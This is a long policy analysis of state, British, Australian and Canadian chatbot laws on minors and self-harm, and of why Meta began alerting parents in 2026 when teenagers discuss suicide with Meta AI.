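Most of the state laws also exempt virtual assistants, according to *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Such an exemption could mean that a law doesn't cover Meta AI at all. SB 243's exemption is narrower and applies only to stand-alone devices such as smart speakers.

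No court appears to have decided whether Meta AI is a companion chatbot under any of these laws. Meta's AI characters fit the definitions more easily.

### One conversation under SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Suppose that Meta AI counts as a companion chatbot, and that in July 2026 a 15-year-old in Fresno, whose mother supervises her Teen Account, tells it she wants to hurt herself.

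Even before the girl typed anything, the law barred Meta from letting the chatbot engage with users unless it maintained a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Meta must show the girl that notice even if she has no wish to die, and it would have to show the same notice to a 40-year-old who sent her message. Meta must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

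It is less clear whether Meta breaks the law if the chatbot misses her message. Her lawyer could argue that the referral is part of the protocol, so a company that doesn't send one has failed to maintain the protocol. Meta could reply that the law requires a procedure, not perfect detection. That reply would be reasonable if the chatbot missed one message in a thousand, but much weaker if it still failed as often as it did in Common Sense Media's August 2025 tests.

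Meta knows from her account that she is 15, so three more duties apply. It must tell her that she is talking to an AI. During continuing use, it must remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. These duties do little to help a girl who wants to hurt herself, and a 20-minute chat would end before the first reminder.

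If she had given Meta a false birth date, even these duties might not apply. They depend on the operator knowing that the user is under 18, and the law firm ZwillGen noted that SB 243 does not explain when an operator knows this. The firm suggested that another California law, AB 1043, may help, because it makes operating systems and app stores collect users' ages. The crisis referral requirement applies whether or not the operator knows that the user is a minor.

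SB 243 does not require Meta to:

- tell the girl's mother
- have a person read the conversation
- contact emergency services, even if the danger is immediate
- check on her the next day.

The state would learn of the conversation only as part of an annual total. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will post the data online. The first report should therefore include any referral the girl received in July 2026. The count will leave out teenagers whose messages the chatbot failed to recognize, so a low number could mean either that few users were in distress or that the software missed many of them.

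SB 243 relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The girl would have no claim over the missing alert if Meta AI referred her to a helpline. She could sue if it failed to refer her and that omission injured her, but at 15 she would normally need an adult to bring the case, and SB 243 gives adults no way to find out that the conversation happened.

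### The bill Newsom vetoed and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, having sexually explicit interactions with a child, or certain other harms, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). Newsday reported that the state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation.

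The bill's reach would have depended largely on how courts read "foreseeably capable". No developer can prove that a language model will never encourage self-harm, whatever a user types, so a strict reading would have barred minors from every companion chatbot. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it risked an unintended total ban. A looser reading would have barred minors only from products with known, serious failures. Given Common Sense Media's findings, those could have included Meta AI, if it counted as a companion chatbot. Sending alerts to parents would not then have made it lawful to offer Meta AI to minors.

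James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, called the veto "deeply disappointing". The technology industry had argued that the bill was so broad it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Early that year, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The legislature then passed SB 1119, which it named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

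Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is weaker than that. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of these:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so, if the two accounts are linked and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child
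- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

A company can choose the crisis line every time and never contact a parent. If no parent's account is linked, the crisis line is the only option listed.

If the girl in Fresno sent the same message in July 2027, after these duties begin, Meta would have to refer her to a crisis service. It would need to do more only if it judged the threat credible and imminent, and then a button connecting her to 988 would be enough. The alerts Meta launched in 2026 also cover signs of risk that fall short of an imminent threat.

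SB 1119 gives operators a firmer duty to parents, but it applies after the harm has occurred. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. These records would give a parent evidence, and SB 243 did not require operators to keep them.

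Some of the new rules may require Meta to change its alerts. Meta will have to tell teenagers with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may hear about risks to their safety. It has not said whether teenagers learn of the chat alerts. Reviewers will also have to judge whether the exception for notices that could endanger the child applies. A girl who is desperate because her father beats her may be in more danger if he receives the alert, and a reviewer would have to recognize this from what she wrote.

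SB 1119 will also limit children's chatbot use by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations must also be off by default, except for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective safeguards.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue if a failure in the crisis protocol causes actual harm, but purely emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. SB 1119 gives them no right to sue a company for failing to notify them after a death or serious injury, so enforcing that duty is up to prosecutors.

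Large operators must also arrange an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and publish a high-level summary. The auditor must describe how the company tested its protections. The audit could give parents some independent evidence about Meta's crisis procedures.

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in California's chatbot protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so those duties presumably end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements start. The crisis referral requirement continues throughout, because it applies to users of every age. SB 1119 also keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so Meta could still dispute whether either law covers Meta AI.

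### New York, Connecticut and other states

New York acted before California. Its legislature included a law on AI companions in the May 2025 state budget, and the law took effect on 5 November that year. Companies must disclose that their companions are not human and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to hotlines, according to WAER's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* explained that companies must also have protocols to detect such thoughts.

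The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violations, or about $5.5 million for a full year. The money goes to a state suicide prevention fund, Newsday reported. The law does not require companies to notify parents. Keith Brown, a Republican assemblyman, told the newspaper he wished the law had included parental controls.

New York went further in its 2026 budget, though descriptions of the new rule differ. A tracker in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists it as a ban on AI companions for minors on social media platforms. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Proposal to Protect Kids Online Included in State Budget* describes it as limiting AI companions by default. The difference matters because a parent can usually switch off a default but not a ban. Either version would mainly restrict access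 rather than require an alert.

The legislature also passed S9051 in June 2026, a bill that would stop AI companions from using features lawmakers consider unsafe for minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that Common Sense Media supported it. The state's Business Council argued that the bill's broad definition of a chatbot would effectively keep minors from essential online tools. On 1 July, while the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked her to veto it.

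Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), but its chatbot rules do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The definition in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is even broader than California's. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, whether or not they can meet a user's social needs. The act exempts narrow, task-specific tools, but Meta AI answers questions on almost anything.

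Connecticut's crisis protocol requires the company to use evidence-based methods to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and to refer the user to resources including 988. If the user expresses such a risk again, the chatbot must refer them to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practice. A girl who says the next evening that she still wants to hurt herself should therefore get more than the same phone number. The word "clearly" may exclude the indirect hints that chatbots missed in Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests.

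The company must also take measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging users to hide things from their parents when it knows or has reason to believe those users are minors. Parents are entitled to tools for managing screen time and account settings, but the company does not have to alert them, through those tools or otherwise, when a minor tells the chatbot about suicide. Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, under a state trade practices law that allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation.

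MultiState counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require companies to refer users at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis resources. Georgia and Washington also require referrals for self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island require them for threats to other people. MultiState's survey does not list notifying parents among the common requirements.

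In February 2026, JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* described an Oregon bill, SB 1546, that would make a chatbot interrupt a conversation when it detected suicidal thoughts. Oregon enacted the bill later that year. Interrupting makes sense if the chatbot is likely to make things worse, but it may conflict with the clinicians' advice to Meta not to end such chats abruptly.

Georgia also enacted a law in 2026. A version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* (2026) defined parental controls as features that let parents support a child's use of a companion, including usage limits, feature restrictions or "transparency tools". Meta's alerts could count as a transparency tool, but so could its tab showing the broad topics a teenager has discussed. A law requiring such controls might therefore not require alerts.

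### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. It mostly regulates search engines and services where users encounter one another's content, so it fits chatbots awkwardly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share the chatbot or its output with other users on the service. A chatbot that searches several websites or databases may also count as a search service.

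Ofcom reads the Act as clearly covering an AI character that one user creates and others can talk to. It is less clear whether the Act covers a private reply from Meta AI. A reply to a teenager's question might fall under the rules for search if Meta AI searched the web to answer it, but might not if the model answered alone, even though the teenager would see no difference.

Where the Act applies, services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-harm. This would cover a chatbot that helped plan a suicide, but probably not one that answered kindly and left out a helpline number, because the Act targets harmful content more than failure to offer help.

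In February 2026 the British government said it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in England and Wales, so the change would address the most dangerous replies. But those duties don't require providers to contact a parent. The Act's provisions for parents and suicide are mostly meant to help bereaved parents find out what their child did on the largest services.

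Australia has rules specifically for AI companions. They are in codes that industry bodies drafted and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered in September 2025. Registration made the codes mandatory from 9 March 2026. They require services with AI companions to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where necessary.

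It is less certain how fully the codes cover a general assistant. They mainly try to prevent children from reaching harmful material and, as the regulator has described them, do not require a company to tell a parent what the child wrote. At 15, the girl in the example would also be too young for an Instagram account in Australia.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's Parliament had not passed Bill C-34 by 24 August 2026, although one news aggregator reported that it passed in June and gave this as the reason Meta included the country in its launch. The government introduced the bill on 10 June, and the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) page recorded no second-reading debate, committee stage or votes by late July. On 24 August, the page still placed the bill at second reading. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* (2026),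 thought it unlikely to become law before the end of 2026.

The bill therefore could not have required Meta to send alerts in July. Meta might have been preparing for it, but showing that would need evidence about the company's plans.

C-34 would create two statutes, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). One, the Digital Safety Act, would impose duties on online services, and the other would establish a commission to enforce that Act. Unlike most of the US laws, C-34 addresses AI chatbots in general, so Meta could not avoid it merely by showing that Meta AI is not a companion chatbot. But it might apply only to services above a certain size, and the government left the user threshold, among other details, to later regulations.

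The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, according to Global News. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful replies and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety advocacy group, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details. One detail is whether a crisis protocol must include a parent, a friend or only a helpline.

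The commission did not yet exist in July 2026. It would be able to inspect companies, order them to comply and impose financial penalties, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* (2026).

### What applied when the alerts began

| Law | Status on 16 July 2026 | Does it cover Meta AI? | Must the company tell a parent? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
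| California SB 243 | In force | Probably | No | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Not yet passed; main duties start July 2027 | Probably | One of two options in an imminent crisis; required after known serious self-harm or death, if practicable | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each violation; some private lawsuits |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Doubtful | No | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
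| Connecticut SB 5 | Passed; chatbot duties start January 2027 | Probably | No | Attorney general |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | In force | Partly | No | Ofcom, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australia's eSafety codes | In force | Uncertain | No | eSafety Commissioner, through court penalties of up to A$49.5 million |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before Parliament | Probably, if large enough | Not settled | A new commission, through financial penalties |

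No law in force in July 2026 appears to have required Meta to alert parents when a teenager told Meta AI about suicide or self-harm. The California and New York laws then in force required a referral to a crisis service, and the British and Australian rules concerned harmful content. Another state's law could still contain such a duty in its detailed text, but MultiState's survey of the twelve states shows no sign of one.

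## What Meta changed, when, and whether the pressure caused it

No law seems to have required Meta to alert parents, and people disagree about why it did. Meta cites parents' needs and experts' advice. Josh Golin, who heads the campaign group Fairplay, attributed Meta's first alerts, which covered Instagram searches, to the trials the company was facing at the time.

The public evidence makes it likely that, without pressure, Meta would have launched the chat alerts later or in another form. It does not prove that Meta would never have launched them. The link between criticism and some of Meta's earlier changes is much clearer.

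### From avoiding the subject to telling a parent

On 29 August 2025, the day after Common Sense Media published its findings on Meta AI and suicide, Meta said it would add guardrails "as an extra precaution". Its chatbots would stop talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and direct them to expert resources, according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* noted that Meta described these measures as temporary, with further controls to follow. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, told the BBC that robust testing should happen before a product goes on the market.

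On 17 October, Meta announced parental controls for AI characters, due in early 2026. By then it had restricted teenagers to a small group of characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents could already limit a teenager's total time on an app, including time spent talking to AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta did not mention alerts about self-harm in the announcement.

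Meta suspended the characters for teenagers before delivering those controls. On 23 January 2026 it said teenagers worldwide would lose access in the coming weeks, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its software classified as teenagers. It said it was building a new version to give people "an even better experience", and that the parental controls would apply to that version.

Meta announced its first alerts to parents on 26 February. Instagram would notify supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Instagram already blocked these searches and showed helplines instead. The terms include the word "suicide" and phrases that promote self-harm or suggest the teenager wants to hurt themselves. Parents get an email, text or WhatsApp message, plus a notification in the app that opens a full-screen explanation and a link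 to expert advice.

Meta chose a threshold of a few searches within a short period after studying how people search on Instagram and consulting its advisers on suicide and self-harm. The search alerts started in the four countries where the chat alerts later began. Meta extended the search alerts to the European Union, Brazil and India in May and to the rest of the world by August.

In the February post, Meta also promised similar alerts for "certain AI experiences", to come later in 2026. The one specific reason it gave was that teenagers were increasingly turning to AI for support.

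In April, Meta gave parents the tab that shows the topics a teenager has discussed with Meta AI. Teenagers can see the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Meta also repeated its promise of alerts and published questions, developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center, that parents could use to start a conversation about AI. The chat alerts followed on 16 July.

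In less than eleven months, Meta went from telling its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers to having Meta AI respond with support and alerting a parent if the family uses supervision. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta had maintained throughout that its chatbots should direct teenagers to help. But a company worried only about lawsuits would have good reason to keep its chatbots from discussing self-harm, since a refusal is unlikely to contain harmful advice. Clinicians' concern that a refusal can feel like rejection explains the change better.

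A chatbot that keeps talking also gives the company more evidence that a teenager is in danger, which makes it harder to justify telling no one. Meta may have introduced the softer replies and the alerts together for that reason, though it has not said so.

### OpenAI's notifications came first

On 2 September 2025, days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, the company promised to add notifications for parents. B360's *OpenAI and Meta say they’re fixing AI chatbots* (2025) quoted OpenAI's plan to alert parents when a teenager was "in a moment of acute distress". OpenAI launched the feature on 29 September, nearly five months before Meta promised its own version and more than nine months before Meta released it.

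OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a process much like the one Meta later adopted. A parent and a teenager link their accounts. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews the conversations it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent. Parents don't get transcripts, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that notifications would probably arrive hours after the software flagged a conversation.

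| | OpenAI at launch, September 2025 | Meta at launch, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who can get alerts | Those with an account linked to the teenager's | Those who supervise the teenager on Instagram |
| What justifies an alert | Signs of acute distress | Signs that the teenager may be at risk, even if ambiguous |
| Reviewers | A small, specially trained team | Not described |
| Speed | Hours, according to MindSite News | Not disclosed |
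| Chat transcript for parents | No | No |
| Can parents decline alerts? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Contact with emergency services | Procedure still in development | Feature still in development |

Meta's stated threshold looks lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's term, "acute distress", suggests a crisis, whereas Meta tells its reviewers to send an alert when they can't tell what a teenager meant. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI also said it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent, and neither company has published its criteria. OpenAI disclosed more about its reviewers, but only that they were few and had special training.

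The similarity does not prove that Meta copied OpenAI. Two companies that ask specialists how to warn parents without exposing everything a teenager says could easily arrive at the same design. Meta had also used nearly the same language about false alarms for its search alerts in February. But Meta must have known about OpenAI's notifications, which the press covered widely. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, an article about Meta's own October controls, described them.

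OpenAI has since offered a similar service to adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a user over 18 can nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers find a serious safety concern. Meta has announced nothing comparable for adults, but it plans to contact emergency services when an adult is at imminent risk of suicide.

Character.AI took a stricter approach, announcing that it would end open conversations with its chatbots for under-18s on 25 November 2025, with a two-hour daily limit until then, according to KBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens*. Meta suspended its own characters for teenagers about two months after that ban began, so it followed a competitor on characters as well as on alerts.

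### Who had asked for alerts to parents

Most of Meta's critics had asked for something other than alerts to parents. The ten senators who wrote to Zuckerberg in August 2025 asked about referrals to mental health services. Senator Markey wanted Meta to bar minors from its chatbots, and California's SB 243 required a crisis notice to the user. These demands alone don't easily explain why Meta chose to alert parents.

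But two proposals called for alerts before Meta promised them. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act on 4 September 2025, two days after OpenAI announced its plan. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025) would require a company to "immediately inform" a parent of any interaction in which a minor expressed thoughts of self-harm or suicide. *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025), from the Office of Senator Husted, listed this among the bill's main requirements.

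The CHAT Act was stricter than what Meta built. Every minor would need a parent's verified account and consent to use a companion chatbot, so every teenager lawfully using one would have a parent to alert. The duty to inform parents "immediately" would leave little time for human review, and it had no exception for remarks a reviewer thought harmless. However, the bill covered only chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, companionship, therapy or similar interaction. Meta AI probably falls outside that definition, although Meta's AI characters might not.

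The other proposal, a California ballot measure, fits Meta AI better. Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced on 9 January 2026 that they were merging their rival measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would cover chatbots in general and require controls through which parents "receive parental alerts if their kids show signs of self-harm". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported the alert requirement the same day. Meta promised its chat alerts just under seven weeks later.

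The measure still had to qualify for the November ballot, which required 874,641 signatures, and the state had until 25 June to decide whether it had enough, according to CalMatters (2026). If voters approved it, the measure would amend the state constitution. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, warned that this would make it hard to revise. A company that expected the measure to pass would therefore have had reason to start building alerts early and to design them so it could keep them for years.

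Experts had asked for alerts too, though less formally. When Meta launched the search alerts, it quoted Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, who called them the kind of change child safety experts "have been pushing for". This is weak evidence of what the field wanted, because Meta chose which experts to quote and Hinduja's center later worked with Meta on its questions for parents. But it suggests that the idea was circulating before the chat alerts.

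### What the order of events rules out

Meta was already building the chat alerts when it promised them on 26 February 2026, so later events cannot explain its decision to build them. Those events include the jury verdicts in March, the Senate committee's vote on the GUARD Act in April, and the New Mexico order and multistate settlement in August. New chatbot laws passed after February could have affected only the alerts' timing or design.

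The dates rule out the verdicts as causes, but Meta could have acted because it feared them. The New Mexico trial had a date well before it opened, and Meta had been negotiating with the other states for more than two years by the time it settled. Its lawyers could foresee that jurors, judges and attorneys general would soon be deciding how seriously it took children's safety.

They also narrow the period in which Meta probably changed its plans. In October, less than three weeks after OpenAI's notifications went live, Meta described its plans for parents and AI at some length without mentioning alerts. Four months later it was building them. Character.AI's ban, Common Sense Media's second critical assessment, the ballot measure, and the opening of the New Mexico trial all came in between. Meta may already have been working on alerts in October without saying so. If it wasn't, OpenAI's example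 alone was not enough to persuade it.

### What journalists and critics infer from timing

Ortutay's Associated Press article *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (2026) reported the February announcement while Meta was on trial in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Golin told Ortutay that Instagram was "clearly making this move now because the company is currently on trial". He was talking about the search alerts and cited no internal document.

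Other outlets suggested a connection without asserting one. CBS News' *Instagram to alert parents when teens search for info on suicide* described the February alerts as Meta's latest effort to improve safety while it "faces heat" over social media's effects on young people. In July, The Next Web cited growing scrutiny of AI companies as context for the chat alerts. Both descriptions are accurate as background, but a reader could easily mistake them for findings about Meta's motives.

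Timing alone is poor evidence that the pressure caused Meta's changes, because the pressure was nearly constant. Between 14 August 2025 and 16 July 2026 there were at least 14 prominent critical reports, bills, hearings, inquiries and court events concerning Meta or chatbots in general. More than 80% of the days in that period fell within 30 days after one of them. Even if Meta had picked its announcement dates at random, reporters could have connected most of them to a recent event.

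Such a coincidence is only weak evidence that pressure caused the announcement. Suppose an announcement caused by pressure would always come within 30 days of a prominent event, while one timed by chance would do so 84% of the time. The timing would then multiply the odds that pressure was the cause by 1 / 0.84, or about 1.2, raising a 50% probability to about 54%.

Golin's version is stronger because it is more specific. The New Mexico jury trial lasted about seven weeks, roughly 15% of the period, so an announcement was less likely to fall within it by chance. But he pointed to the trials after seeing the announcement date. If Meta had announced the alerts in November, a critic could have pointed to the GUARD Act instead.

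The February post does support Golin's suspicion in one respect, because it announced the search alerts a week before their launch but the chat alerts nearly five months before theirs. Companies often announce unfinished products, and Meta may have wanted to answer the obvious question about AI before anyone asked it. Still, the early announcement let Meta show jurors, legislators and parents that it was acting before it had chat alerts to release.

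### What internal documents show

The most informative documents come from the New Mexico case. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported on files that became public on 26 January. The files indicated that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that, in one exchange, a Meta employee wrote that "we pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI team's leaders had pushed back and cited a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the New Mexico attorney general of "cherry picking documents" to create a flawed picture.

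The message is one employee's second-hand account of Zuckerberg's decision, and it concerns an off switch rather than alerts about self-harm. If it is accurate, it counts against the idea that Meta's later controls came from internal safety work alone. Staff had argued for parental controls and lost, but in October 2025 Meta promised parents a way to turn off chats with AI characters. Public criticism is the most obvious explanation for the change, although competitors had also acted and more teenagers may have been using the chatbots.

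Even then, Meta provided only part of what the employee described. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that parents still could not turn off the Meta AI assistant.

The January suspension of AI characters shows how hard it is to infer a cause from such documents. Meta announced it three days before the files became public and ten days before the trial. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) noted that the FTC and the Texas attorney general were investigating, and that Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the New Mexico trial. As the defendant, Meta presumably knew what the files contained. It is reasonable to suspect that the company wanted to end teenagers' access to the characters before the trial began, but no public document confirms it.

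There is much better evidence that pressure caused some earlier changes. Meta confirmed that it had removed the passages on romance with children from its chatbot standards after Reuters asked about them. The August 2025 restrictions are nearly as clear a case. They came a day after Common Sense Media's findings and dealt with the same subject, so their timing is more persuasive than that of the February or July changes.

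No comparable evidence exists for the chat alerts. The public documents don't show who proposed them, when Meta approved them or what alternatives it rejected.

### Weighing the explanations

**Litigation** explains the date of the February announcement better than it explains the chat alerts. The cases then at trial were mostly about social media, and no court had ordered Meta to tell parents about teens' conversations with its chatbot. But visible improvements help a company on trial over children's safety, and some attorneys general responded warmly. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Encourages Parents to Sign Up for Supervision Tools* (2026), published the day Meta announced the search alerts, Dave Yost urged parents to enroll. A day later, the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Thanks Meta For Efforts to Improve Youth Safety* (2026) praised the company for "doing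 the right thing". Both states later joined the August settlement.

That settlement requires Meta to send search alerts, which it had been sending since March. The states may have asked for them during negotiations. If so, the litigation caused the search alerts and indirectly helped produce the chat alerts modelled on them. It's just as possible that Meta offered to commit in writing to something it already did. The parties have not published their negotiating positions.

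**Expected laws** explain the choice of feature better, because the California ballot measure proposed almost exactly what Meta built. Meta may have wanted to prepare for such a rule or to show that it was unnecessary. If Meta hoped to satisfy Husted, it failed, because two weeks after the launch he and Senator Kim introduced a new version of the CHAT Act that would still require notification when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts (Office of Senator Husted, 2026).

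**Competition** probably mattered. OpenAI showed that such alerts were feasible, which made it awkward for Meta to tell parents and legislators that it had none. The alerts themselves don't attract teenage users, few of whom would choose a chatbot because it might contact a parent.

Competition and outside pressure overlap as explanations. OpenAI announced its notifications after the Raine family's lawsuit and consulted Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its parental controls. Some of the pressure that affected Meta may therefore have reached it through a competitor that had yielded first.

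**Experts' advice** is Meta's preferred explanation, and it best fits the details of the changes. Clinicians and advisers could have persuaded Meta to soften the chatbot's replies, include guidance for parents and keep the teenager's words private. It is harder to judge how much they influenced the decision to send alerts at all. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely says he advocated for the approach, but Meta has not published its advisers' recommendations or any account of advice it rejected. Meta had also consulted specialists on suicide for years without offering parents such an alert.

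**Meta's own safety work** made the chat alerts easier to build. By July it could already reach supervising parents, had advice to give them and had some experience of how they reacted to the search alerts. Extending the alerts to chats was a natural next step, which Meta might eventually have taken without outside criticism. But this work explains how Meta was able to add the chat alerts better than it explains why Meta waited until 2026. Teenagers had been able to use its chatbots since at least 2023, when Senator Markey first wrote to the company about them.

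The evidence suggests that Meta would probably not have promised the chat alerts by February 2026 without outside pressure, including the pressure that had already led OpenAI to act. The internal message about Zuckerberg's decision and the close match with the ballot measure are stronger evidence of this than the overlap with the trials. A single internal memo could overturn this judgment, such as a plan for parent alerts that Meta had approved before April 2025. A January 2026 memo recommending alerts because of the ballot measure would do much to prove the stronger claim. Meta's sworn answers to the FTC may contain such evidence.

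### What could still have changed after February

Meta launched the alerts within the period it had promised, so there is no sign that the March verdicts or the new bills sped up the launch, though they may have kept Meta from delaying it.

Meta changed its description of the feature. In February it planned to notify parents when a teenager "attempts to engage in certain types of conversations" about suicide or self-harm. By July the criterion was whether the chat suggested the teenager might be at risk, and Meta had added a human review before each alert. A student who asked for help with an essay on suicide prevention might have set off an alert under the February wording, but the July version gives a reviewer the chance to recognize that the request is for schoolwork.

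Meta says it chose which conversations warrant an alert based on its work with parents and experts, and that it uses human review because an alert can cause distress. Both reasons are plausible, and politicians had not publicly pressed for a narrower trigger. The CHAT Act would have required an immediate notice whenever a minor expressed thoughts of self-harm, so on this point Meta moved away from the strictest demand for alerts.

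## Whom the alerts reach and how they can fail

Most teenagers who tell Meta AI that they want to hurt themselves probably don't set off an alert, because few families seem to use Instagram's supervision tools. Even when a family does use them, Meta has to know that the user is a teenager, the chat has to take place in an app and an account that the alerts cover, the software has to flag it, and a reviewer has to pass it on in time. The outcome then depends on how the parent responds.

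Even a prompt and accurate alert can do harm. A teenager may fear the parent who receives it, or stop telling anyone how she feels once she learns that Meta contacted her parents.

### Age, accounts and apps

A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old has an adult account, so her parents get no alerts. Meta is trying to find more of these users. *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* (Hussain, 2026) reported in November that the company was expanding its age-estimation software worldwide and had begun using Apple's age information in Australia.

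Younger teenagers are the hardest to identify. The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta found that a 13-year-old usually lacks the driver's license or purchase history that someone close to 18 often has. A federal privacy law also restricts the data about younger children that Meta could use to train its software. According to the New Mexico Courts judgment, Meta spent considerable time presenting evidence that adolescents get around its age checks. When it announced the August settlement, Meta called on app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to apps.

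Even with better age detection, parents get alerts only if they set up supervision. A supervised 15-year-old could still open a second account and talk to Meta AI there. The settlement requires Meta to tell supervising parents when a teenager creates or links another account, but Meta can do so only if it detects that both accounts belong to the same person.

Meta has not clearly stated whether the self-harm alerts cover the separate Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta began letting parents supervise that app on 5 October 2026. Parents can see the topics a teenager has raised there and turn on the Limited Content setting.

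Teenagers can also use other companies' chatbots, which Meta's alerts cannot cover. In the Pew survey, nearly three times as many teenagers used ChatGPT as used Meta AI.

### How many families use supervision

The best public figure on take-up dates from the end of 2022. Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by then, people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, according to a passage that ITP Live quoted. Instagram had introduced the tool only that year, so a low figure isn't surprising. But the Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* reported that child safety experts inside the company had long warned against relying on such features because people rarely used them.

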